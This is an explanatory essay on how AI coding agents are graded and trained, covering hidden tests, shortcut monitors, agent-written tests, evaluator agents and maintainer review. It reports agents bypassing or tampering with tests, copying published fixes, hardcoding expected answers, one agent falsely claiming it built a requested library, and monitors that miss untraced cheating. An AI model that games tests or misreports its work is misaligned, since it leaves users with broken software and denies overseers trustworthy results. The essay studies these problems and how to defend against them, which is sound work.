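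Benchmark operators or buyers could use the same kind of judge to decide which unfinished attempts to continue. With eight candidates per task, this raised the success rate of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model to 67.6%, compared with 63.4% for the best method that chose among completed attempts without running the tests.

### Protecting the tests

Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so it can reinforce cheating, which is often less work than programming. On the same SWE-Marathon task, attempts to get around the tests used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts.

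Hidden tests are the most basic protection. Desai and colleagues keep them and the reference outputs away from the agent until it has finished.

Grading on a separate machine is also safer. An agent that has worked on one machine for hours may have changed the tools or settings there, on purpose or by accident. The grader can avoid relying on them by copying only the submitted source code to a clean machine with its own tests and tools. Some danger remains because the submitted code still has to run. Some SWE-Marathon submissions contained code intended to interfere with the tests while the grader was building the software. The software under test should therefore be unable to change the tests or the results file.

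Restricting network access stops an agent from looking up a published solution, and Claude Opus 4.8 Max obtained many of its passes in Cursor's study by doing this kind of lookup. The Qwen team cuts off internet access for tasks that don't need it, and removes later changes from the project's history because they may include the fix. But all the bypass attempts that Desai and colleagues identified took place on the agent's own machine, so cutting off the internet would not have stopped them.

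When a training reward gives partial credit for passed tests, failing a check for cheating has to cancel the whole reward. SWE-Marathon includes guard tests that check for cheating, and a submission that fails one gets a final reward of zero, even though it may still pass a high fraction of the tests. If a trainer simply added one guard to a suite of 3,600 tests and rewarded the fraction passed, an agent caught cheating would lose less than 0.03% of the reward.

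### Reviewing how the agent passed

Tests examine the finished software, so they don't show whether the agent worked out a fix or copied it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team adds a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including the agent's commands, network use, edits and final patch. If the record matches a known kind of shortcut, the monitor reduces the reward. Another AI agent regularly reviews a sample of attempts for new shortcuts, which the team adds to the monitor's list.

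The monitor had a large effect. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, the model's total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so the model would seem to have got worse to anyone who looked only at the tests. Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high, but the share of clean passes fell sharply towards the end of training. A rising test score during training is therefore poor evidence of progress unless somebody also checks how the agent obtained it.

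The improvement in clean passes is harder to interpret. The same monitor set the penalties in training and counted the shortcuts afterwards, so if the model had learned a shortcut the monitor didn't recognize, the table would list those passes as clean. The true rate of shortcuts could be well above 0.56%. The 40.22% may also understate how many tasks the unmonitored model could solve properly, since it might have solved some of them that way if it had not found a shortcut first. Evaluating both models with a different monitor, and without giving them access to outside solutions, would help settle both questions.

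SWE-Marathon's audit has a similar blind spot. A language model read the records of all 1,300 runs and found 132 (10.2%) in which the agent had submitted a deliberate bypass of the tests. None of the 132 received a reward. The rate ranged from 26% of runs for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and zero for MiniMax M2.7.

That is an impressive record against known forms of cheating, but it doesn't show how many bypasses the audit missed. A bypass that left no trace would pass both the tests and the audit. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the rate of missed bypasses, and they treat 10.2% as a lower bound. They also cite earlier research that found that reading agents' records catches cheating that tests miss, but becomes less reliable once training optimizes against it. This matters more for the Qwen monitor, which sets the reward, than for an audit after the fact.

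EvilGenie, a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, is the source of the earlier finding that hidden tests add little to a model judge's detection of cheating. It gives agents 154 hard contest problems, with up to ten hidden tests each, in a setting where cheating is easy. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of them cheated, three used a heuristic that did not solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more programs that used such heuristics passed both the visible and hidden tests.

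GPT-5, which read only the problem and the code, was a much better detector. On clearly specified problems, it wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case of cheating. This evidence is limited, however, because the comparison included only 12 cases of cheating and people closely reviewed only programs that already seemed suspicious. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found model judges much less accurate on SWE-bench. A judge reading a 200,000-line project could therefore miss a lot of cheating.

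Hidden tests can keep incorrect programs from being rewarded even if they don't identify which agents cheated. On the clearly specified problems, only one program from a cheating agent passed the hidden tests, and its solution was correct even though the agent had altered the test script.

EvilGenie also shows that faulty tests encourage cheating. Nine of its problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. The three agents wrote expected answers directly into their programs on four, three and two of these problems, compared with about 2% or less of the clearly specified ones. When a faulty test can't be passed honestly, an all-or-nothing reward can reinforce only the attempts that cheated.

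### Agents that stop when they expect to pass

An agent can also do poor work without breaking any rule. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that guess which tests the grader will run, write a few easy tests of their own, and finish as soon as those pass. An agent building the mug shop might check that an empty basket costs nothing and declare the checkout complete. The agent has not altered a test or stored an answer, so Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, and a monitor that looks for cheating would not flag it.

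Training itself may cause the problem. Fu cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, on an OpenAI model that had no safety training. As training went on, the model acted more and more on its beliefs about what the grader would reward, even when its users or developers wanted something else. Fu also reports, based on observations from training work but without figures, that early stopping tends to get worse in larger and more capable models.

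Existing benchmarks suggest that agents run out of time more often than they stop too early. In SWE-Marathon, 165 of the 526 classified failures were timeouts and 40 were premature stops. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues found that 79% of unsuccessful runs hit the 90-minute limit, while in 19% the agent stopped early. Fourteen of those early stops had a reward of 0.75 or more. Seven models stopped on the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. When so many models stop at the same point, the hidden checks may require something that the instructions do not make clear.

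The form of the reward affects how much an agent gains by continuing. The SWE-Marathon agent that submitted its compiler after passing 778 of 780 visible tests would have earned 99.7% of a fractional reward based on those tests, so passing the last two would have added almost nothing. An all-or-nothing reward makes those two tests decisive, but only if another attempt in the group passes everything. Otherwise, the agent that stopped early gets the same zero as the one that kept working.

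Fu has found that a crude loop that forces the agent to keep working helps considerably, as do better examples of finished work in the training data. Hidden tests that are much more thorough than a quick self-check should also help, because an agent that stops after an easy test of its own will usually lose the reward.

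## Tests written by the agent or by a separate AI

An agent that stops when its own tests pass depends on tests that come from the same reading of the task as its code. Say the mug shop sells a gift set for 100 dollars, sales tax is 20%, and a coupon takes off 10 dollars. The owner wants the coupon to come off before tax, so the customer should pay 108 dollars. The agent misreads the rule and takes the coupon off after tax:

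```python
def total(price, tax_percent, coupon):
    return price * (100 + tax_percent) // 100 - coupon

def test_total():
    assert total(100, tax_percent=20, coupon=10) == 110
```

When an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests can catch slips but not misunderstandings. Suppose the agent misunderstands a pricing rule, and its code charges a customer $110 instead of $108. Its test also expects $110, so it passes. This is a shared error, in which the code and the test contain the same mistake. If the agent had understood the rule but mistyped the formula, the test would have expected $108 and failed.

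When a test and the code it checks share a misreading of the requirements, the harm depends on what the test is for. An agent may write tests to check its own work or to deliver as part of the project, and a separate AI may write them to grade or train another agent. The misreading spoils one delivery if the test is a self-check, but a model trained on the test can learn it.

### Tests an agent writes to check its own work

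It is unclear whether these tests help. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the tasks and wrote new test files on 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote test files on only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%.

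Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also compared four models with themselves. They told two of them to write new test files and the other two not to:

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
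| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant, but the results don't prove that the tests were useless. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could also still run each project's existing tests. An agent building a project from an empty folder has none, so the tests it writes probably matter more.

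Many of the test files checked very little. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and only five that check one. The agent has to judge whether a printed value is right, and if it has misread the coupon rule, it will accept 110 as correct.

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, measured the quality of such tests more directly, using 14,440 programs written for short programming problems. The tests supplied with the problems classified 93% of the programs correctly, compared with 53% for tests written by a model. About 72% of first attempts were correct, so approving every program would probably have been more accurate than using the model's tests. Hu attributes the weakness of model-written tests to wrong expected answers and to blind spots inherited from the model.

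Even these poor tests helped somewhat in choosing among five attempts at the same problem. They raised the success rate from 72.3% to 75.0%, compared with 80.5% for the supplied tests. The method replaced a correct first attempt with a wrong one in only 2 of 2,089 cases, because it kept the first attempt whenever the tests gave no usable result.

Wu and colleagues recommend keeping AI-written tests as regression tests, with a record that the agent used them during development. They advise against counting these tests as independent evidence, because passing a test is weaker evidence once the agent has revised its code to pass it.

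Some agents never run what they have built. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) logged whether agents ran their program's demo before finishing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20% and Gemini Flash in none. Those are older models, but weak self-checking also appeared in nearly all of SWE-Marathon's failed runs.

### A library that its own demo did not use

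An agent can misjudge what needs checking even when it understands the task. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working table component for web pages, with sorting, row selection and resizable columns, and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library for a different web framework. The original program was the specification, which left little room for misreading.

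The researchers, who work at Microsoft, had 222 hidden tests that operate the table in a browser. They ran GitHub's Copilot agent three times with each of two models under three conditions, making 18 runs:

| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs with part of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 to 189 | 148 to 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Could run them, with a warning that they were not the goal | 222 in every run | 161, 221 and 222 | 2 of 6 |
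| Could run them, without the warning | 222 in every run | 221 or 222 | 5 of 6 |

The agents without access wrote real libraries, but left 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours missing or wrong. They checked their work with unit tests that didn't simulate a user clicking on the table. One agent considered a browser test and decided its unit tests already covered the logic.

The agents with access saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Eleven of the 12 runs scored at least 221. In the twelfth, which scored 161, the agent never ran the tests. However, a browser test needs a demo page that uses the library, and the agents wrote that page themselves. In seven runs, the page contained its own code for features such as sorting, while the corresponding part of the library was missing or unused.

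Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the researchers switched off the library's resizing code. The same change in a Claude run made 12 of the 29 fail. Another GPT-5.5 run had no library, only a single 1,758-line file, yet the agent reported that it had built the requested components and passed all 222 tests.

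This is like the mug shop's owner ordering a checkout module for both a website and a phone app, and receiving a demo page with the calculations built into it. The demo would work, but the app's programmers would have no module to use.

Ma and colleagues argue that the tests were fair, since a correct library would pass them all, and blame the agents for not checking their work as a user would. That is reasonable, but the tests also left out the main requirement, that other programs could use the library. A grader could test this with its own demo page. The researchers did so for the six runs without access, though they had to write a different page for each library because each agent had designed its own interface. With one task and 18 runs, the study shows that such failures can happen but not how often.

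Access to the tests also affected whether Claude delivered tests of its own. Its three libraries from the runs without access came with 10 or 11 test files each, but in the six runs with access it delivered none.

### Tests delivered with the project

Engineers who review AI-written fixes strongly prefer fixes that come with a test that fails before the change and passes after it, according to *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026).

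Agents usually supply tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 81.5% of agents' patches edited a test file. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests that agents added caught 68.1% of the faults planted by mutation testing, compared with 45.6% for the older tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests for each task. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the faults that the benchmark's tests missed, so they are worth keeping even when a good suite already exists.

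These figures measure how well the tests detect changes to the code, not whether the code is right. If a planted "fault" makes the coupon code take the coupon off before tax, the total becomes 108 and `test_total` fails. Mutation testing counts this as a success, although the change corrected the program. A suite that shares many of the code's errors can therefore get an excellent mutation score, and its tests will fail when someone later fixes those errors.

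A test that fails before a fix and passes after it at least responds to the change. But *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports that agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and that few of the tests were recorded failing and then passing.

The number of tests is a poor measure of their quality. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), models had to write tests that covered specified behaviour and caught broken code. The better models wrote fewer, more precise tests.

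Delivered tests also go out of date as the project grows. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode repaired tests that failed, but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. If the shop adds gift wrapping for 2 dollars, an old checkout test without gift wrapping will keep passing. These agents respond mainly to failures, so nothing prompts them to extend the test.

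The most useful part of a delivered test for a buyer may be its expected answer. The shop's owner might not notice the coupon mistake in the formula, but could easily see that a customer who owes 108 dollars is charged 110. Reading a few dozen expected answers for the most important rules takes an hour or two and is one of the few quick ways to find a shared error.

### Tests that one AI writes to grade another

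A separate AI can avoid copying mistakes from the code by writing its tests before the code exists. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, a separate agent reads the requirements and writes acceptance tests in plain language before anyone builds the game. The test programs that later carry out these tests must follow the requirements, not the game's code, and they run on a copy of the game whose rules they may not change.

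That rules out one source of shared error, but two agents can still misread a sentence in the same way, especially if they use the same model. Hu cites research by Lu and colleagues, which found that checking works better when the checking model is less similar to the one that solved the problem. A grader could also have two different models write the expected answers. If one gives 108 and the other 110, the owner has to settle the rule before grading begins.

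*SWEPatchTest* provides the most thorough measurement of AI-written tests as graders. Its 619 tasks come from three benchmarks and ten programming languages, with 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones. An agent reads the issue and writes tests, and the benchmark runs those tests on every patch for the task. These are four of the 12 agents it compared:

| Test writer | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every patch sorted correctly |
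|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

Neither of the first two percentages means much alone, because a suite that fails every program rejects 100% of the incorrect patches and an empty suite accepts 100% of the correct ones. The last column is very strict because a suite must judge every patch for a task correctly, and a task has about 133 patches on average.

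The best balance between accepting correct patches and rejecting incorrect ones depends on how the tests are used. If half of 100 patches were correct, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would accept about 25 correct patches and at most 6 incorrect ones, so at least four in five accepted patches would be correct. That is a good filter for someone who has many candidates and needs only one. But a trainer who used the same tests as a reward would fail to reward about half of the correct attempts, and a buyer who used them to check a single correct delivery would have about an even chance of rejecting it.

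Both mistakes can occur in the same suite. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the old code and passed on the human fix, as they should. But they did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so they accepted a patch that the benchmark counts as incorrect. They also required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests do not, so they rejected a correct patch.

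The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty list. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly wrong to invent a requirement, but ignoring the order was less clearly a mistake. Some of the errors in the table may therefore come from the official tests, although the researchers removed tasks whose tests seemed weak or too strict. They also removed tasks that existing test writers handled consistently, so the percentages are probably lower than on ordinary tasks.

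On the 110 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer engineering work, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 96.8% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 34.3% of the correct ones. Length may not be the cause, because the tasks differ in other ways and DeepSWE has fewer correct patches to test with. Still, this is a bad sign for larger projects, where correct solutions can differ in many more ways.

Learning to write good tests may also make a model better at programming. The researchers trained one copy of a Qwen model on records of successful repairs, and another on the same records plus examples of good test writing. The second copy solved 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 67.5% for the first, and 63.3% of SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 55.1%. But it had about three times as much training data, and the researchers did not test a copy trained on an equal amount of extra repair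 records, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

### Training a coder and a test writer together

Human-written tests are scarce, and a fixed set becomes too easy as a model improves, so several teams have trained models to write code and tests at the same time. *RM -RF* (2026) describes two early systems. In CURE, a coder and a tester learn from each other's results. In UTRL, the test writer learns to catch the coder's bugs, and the coder learns to avoid them.

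The obvious danger is collusion. If one model writes both the code and the tests, it can earn a high reward with tests that are trivial to pass. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, avoid this by training two separate models with opposing rewards:

1. The code model writes several solutions to a problem.
2. The test model reads each solution and writes five tests intended to break it.
3. A program runs the tests on a reference solution and corrects any wrong expected answers.
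4. The code model earns more for each test its solution passes. The test model earns more when its tests are valid and the solution fails them.

The system also keeps the tests that earlier solutions failed and runs them again to keep old bugs from returning. The researchers trained models of three sizes on 9,688 problems. The mid-sized model averaged 66.2% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 65.1% after training on human-written tests. For the largest model, the advantage was only 0.4 points, but this still means that AI-written tests can replace human-written ones on problems of this kind without lowering scores.

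Wang and colleagues had to balance two parts of the test model's reward, one for valid tests and one for tests that the code failed. The model ended up writing trivial tests when they used only the first part, and training became unstable when they used only the second.

The method also depends heavily on the reference solution. In a separate evaluation, only 37% of the largest test model's tests were right on the first try, even after training. The reference solution corrects such errors during training and prevents shared errors, but a new shop has none.

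Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, do without one. A single model writes several programs and several tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It then looks for the largest or most convincing group of programs and tests that agree, and rewards the programs in that group. For the coupon rule, the results might look like this:

| | Two tests that expect 110 | One test that expects 108 |
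|---|---|---|
| Three programs that take the coupon off after tax | pass | fail |
| One program that takes it off before tax | fail | pass |

The three wrong programs form the larger group, so they would get the reward instead of the correct program. Training would then make the misreading more common, so the next group that agreed on it would be larger.

On short programming problems, the method works only if the majority is right often enough. It improved one model's code generation by up to 14.5% relative to its score before training. Fan and colleagues also reward tests for catching planted faults, to discourage trivial tests.

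Another problem, called selector drift, arises because the rule that picks the winning group makes assumptions about how reliable the programs and tests are, and these become less accurate as the model changes during training. Adjusting the rule using as few as ten problems with known answers raised the improvement to 21.6%, close to the result of training with real tests. Even a few answers from outside the system can apparently correct a great deal, so it is probably worth an owner's time to settle a few expected results.

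*ACE* (2026) avoids wrong expected answers by having its model write only test inputs, which are designed to make programs fail. The model then judges programs by how they behave when they run. Like other checks without expected answers, this can expose crashes but cannot determine whether a total should be 108 or 110.

Code-A1 and ZeroCoder both used short problems, where a program takes seconds to write and run. Comparing many complete shops in this way would take far longer, and a test could run on all of them only if they used the same names and interfaces.

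### An evaluator agent for whole projects

For projects built from scratch, the Qwen team replaced the fixed suite with an evaluator agent that writes its own checks for each submission. *The Verification Horizon* describes how it works:

1. The evaluator reads the specification and splits it into a checklist of functions that it can verify.
2. It inspects the finished project and tests each item.
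3. It reports the share of items that passed, along with an overall score for the project.

The overall score exists because some items matter far more than others.

To test the evaluator, the team used the 104 libraries of NL2Repo-Bench. Six models had written versions of each library, and the team kept up to four versions with different scores on the library's original tests. The main question was how often the evaluator gave its highest score to the version that did best on those tests. The team revised the evaluator's instructions several times, each time after finding a new kind of failure:

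| Version | What the new instructions dealt with | Picked the best candidate | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It read the code without running it, or wrote only a few simple tests | 57.9% | 8.6 points |
| 2 | It tested single functions but not the whole program | 63.9% | 8.8 points |
| 3 | It repaired the code, reused the project's tests or excused failures | 62.4% | 8.1 points |
| 4 | It read far more of the code than it needed | 67.4% | 8.9 points |
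| 5 | The team added long lists of forbidden commands and further rules | 59.6% | 9.8 points |

The shortfall is the difference between the test score of the best candidate and that of the one the evaluator chose.

The failures behind version 3 are the most serious because they make the grade meaningless. An evaluator that fixes a bug before grading is scoring its own work. One that runs the tests already in the project misses any error the agent made in both the code and the tests. The evaluator also sometimes dismissed a failed test, arguing that the program's different behaviour was acceptable. That can be true when a test is too strict, but here it hid real defects.

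The rise from 57.9% to 67.4% is encouraging but uncertain, because with about 100 tasks each percentage has a margin of error of around nine points. In a later comparison of models, what appears to be the same model with the version 4 instructions picked the best candidate only 62.6% of the time. Version 4 also did not improve the average shortfall. It chose correctly more often, but its wrong choices had larger shortfalls on average.

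Using a stronger model helped more clearly. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best candidate 70.4% of the time, its average shortfall was only 5.2 points, and its results varied less between runs. Qwen 3.7 Plus came close on average, but its accuracy could change by ten points from one run to the next, which would be a serious problem for a buyer who runs the evaluator once.

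The team then used an evaluator to choose training examples. One of its models wrote and graded 19,050 complete projects. Training another model on the projects that scored at least 8 raised its benchmark score from 11.4 to 23.5. The score reached 21.6 with a random sample of the same size, and 24.8 with all the projects, about twice as many. The evaluator therefore seems to help when training examples are limited, but the 1.9-point advantage is small, and the score of the model trained on all the projects varied by more than that between checkpoints. A model that grades its own projects may also miss the errors it made when writing them.

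A more basic limitation is that the team judged the evaluator by its agreement with existing unit tests. If one version of the mug shop sent each receipt to the previous customer, a good evaluator would mark it down. But if no unit test covered receipts, that version might still have the best test score, and the team would count the evaluator's judgment as a mistake.

The experiment shows that the evaluator can partly replace a test suite where none exists. It cannot show that the evaluator detects problems that existing tests miss. To find that out, people would have to examine the projects on which the evaluator and the tests disagree and decide which was right.

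## Requirements that reviewers enforce and tests leave out

Besides checking a change's test results, maintainers read the code, compare it with the project's conventions and think about who will have to alter it later before they merge it. METR has twice compared such reviews with test results on the same AI-written changes, and both times far fewer changes passed review than passed the tests.

### Eighteen tasks, none ready to merge

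METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 used 15 tasks from stdlib, an open-source JavaScript library, and 3 from Hypothesis, an open-source testing tool for Python. The projects' own programmers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the same 18 tasks without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed every test.

METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. None was ready, including the four that had passed the tests. This is how many attempts had each kind of fault:

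| Fault | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Apart from the first row, the faults were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. One passing attempt was a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. It passed all 26 tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the human version. But the agent had written its own code for counting characters when the library already had a function for that, and its tests and documentation were inadequate.

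METR estimated that a person could repair this attempt in 15 minutes. The four passing attempts would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do a task from scratch. An agent can therefore save a lot of work even when a project wouldn't merge any of its attempts without changes.

The exact percentages mean little because only four attempts passed, and a commenter on METR's post on the forum LessWrong warned against relying on them. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than most software has to meet.

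### Maintainers as graders

METR's own staff did those reviews, so a project's real maintainers might have been more lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are all in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, as they would in their normal work, but ignored missing tests.

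Reviewers can also be too strict. To measure this, METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% merge rate gets a corrected score of 50%, because the maintainers accepted its changes half as often as the human-written ones.

Merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores after this correction and 34.9 points below without it. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after the correction. At these averages, the maintainers would reject 61% of the passing changes by the raw figures and 42% by the corrected ones, which METR summarizes as roughly half.

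The correction is based on only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from such a small sample. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That would put the corrected merge rate between 28% and 41%, still well below 58%.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much higher merge rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which it had passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. Changes that didn't work are false passes that better tests could have caught, but tests of behaviour cannot catch working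 code that is poorly written.

Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. A comment as short as "use the existing function" might have been enough to make some of the rejected changes mergeable. METR also expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. A buyer who can send work back should see higher merge rates than these.

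The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025. METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research, lists no repeat of the March study up to mid-November 2026, but other benchmarks provide some newer evidence. In one group of tasks in *SWE Atlas*, from May 2026, models must reorganize code without changing what it does. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks. When a model judge also applied criteria written by engineers, such as whether the old code was gone, the best model in the same comparison passed 38.6%.

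In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write down what they would require before merging a change to their own projects. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on a harder set of tasks. These are weighted scores, not merge rates, so they don't show how far the gap that METR measured has closed. But even the best current models lose more than half the marks when maintainers set the criteria.

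### Which requirements a program can check

A grader can turn some of what reviewers look for into automatic checks. These are common requirements, roughly in order from those that a program can measure to those that need judgment:

| Requirement | Check | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and memory limits | Time the software and record its peak memory on a fixed workload | Slowness with other data or more users |
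| Formatting | Run a linter, a program that flags breaches of style rules | Misleading names and duplicated code |
| Forbidden dependencies | Search the code for banned packages, then build it on a machine without them | Code copied from a banned package |
| Known classes of security fault | Scan the code for risky patterns and attack the running program | New kinds of attack and access rules that nobody stated |
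| Accessibility | Scan pages for missing labels and poor contrast, and operate them by keyboard | Labels that exist but do not help |
| Visual quality | Compare screenshots with an approved design, or use an evaluator agent | Ugly pages that have no approved design |
| Clear design | Limit which files a change may touch, and give a model judge written criteria | Faults that no criterion describes |
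| Useful documentation | Check that it exists and run its examples | Explanations that are accurate but unhelpful |

A program can check speed better than a reviewer can. *SWE-Marathon*, by Desai and colleagues, includes performance gates, which are limits applied after the software passes its correctness tests. One task requires a calculation on a graphics chip to finish within 10,400 microseconds.

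Maintainers rarely measure speed carefully. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine of them produced no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of the 28 cases where a fix came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they did not show that the fix had worked.

A speed test also has to use a realistic amount of data. In the same study, about a third of the performance tests used unrealistically small workloads. A shop's search function that is instant with three products may take ten seconds with 30,000.

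Reviewers also let through faults that simple tools would flag. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged 73.5% of the changes it studied. Many of the merged changes introduced new linter warnings, and some introduced security-scanner warnings that nobody visibly discussed.

Projects also have written rules for contributors, but only some can become checks. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) keeps a rule for its benchmark only if the rule is mandatory, governs the agent's own actions and names evidence that a checker can open. "Add a changelog entry" would qualify, but "keep functions simple" would not. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents' working solutions often left some of a project's explicit requirements unmet, even when the agents had received guidance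 on them.

Checks that only confirm something is present are easy to satisfy without meeting the real need. An accessibility scan checks that each picture has a text description, which software reads aloud to blind customers. The description in `<img src="mug.jpg" alt="image">` will pass the scan, but it doesn't tell a customer what the mug looks like. A program can likewise confirm that every function has a description, but not that a new programmer would understand it.

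Clear design is harder still, because the software may behave perfectly. In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that the program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently did something like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may depend on them.\n";
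```

Only the first line uses the new function. The other goes directly to `std::cerr`, the program's standard channel for errors. Both lines currently appear in the same place, so no test of the output can find a fault. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, half of each warning will go to the file and half to the screen. The project's maintainer made this a reason to reject the change.

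### Working code that is open to attack

A missing security check can do the most damage, because software with a security flaw can still work perfectly for every honest user. For example, a program that unpacks uploaded archives may handle ordinary ones correctly but let a specially made one overwrite files elsewhere on the machine.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often this happens. They removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had an agent rewrite it. The missing code was a function, a whole file or a large part of the project, which gave 450 tasks. The instructions described what the software should do but did not mention security.

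Each task has two hidden test suites. One tests the program's ordinary functions, and the other carries out a real attack on the running program. Only the security suite should fail on the original vulnerable code, and both should pass on the repaired version. Many of the tests that Wu and colleagues had inherited only searched the source text, so they could pass even if the repair appeared only in comments. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues also pasted the lines of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments and required the security tests to fail on that version too.

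The six models' code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%, and the others did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. Each model therefore wrote code that worked but was open to attack on at least 48% of the tasks, and all of that code would have passed an ordinary test suite.

The rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on a different set of 48 tasks, and 86.7% of its attempts produced code that was both working and secure. Wu and colleagues chose difficult vulnerabilities in large projects, so their figures are probably too pessimistic for everyday code.

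Asking the agent for secure code helped only slightly. In the study with Sonnet 5.5, the share of attempts that were secure rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working rose by just over one percentage point.

For most attacks, an agent should fail if it leaves the software vulnerable, even when the instructions never mentioned the risk, since no owner wants strangers to overwrite files. The case for failing it is weaker when the fault depends on an unstated policy, and the agents almost never avoided faults of this kind. Suppose the mug shop shows an order to anyone who types its number into the web address. That exposes customers' home addresses, but the owner may have wanted people to be able to share orders with friends. Whoever writes the tests should put such rules in the instructions before testing for them.

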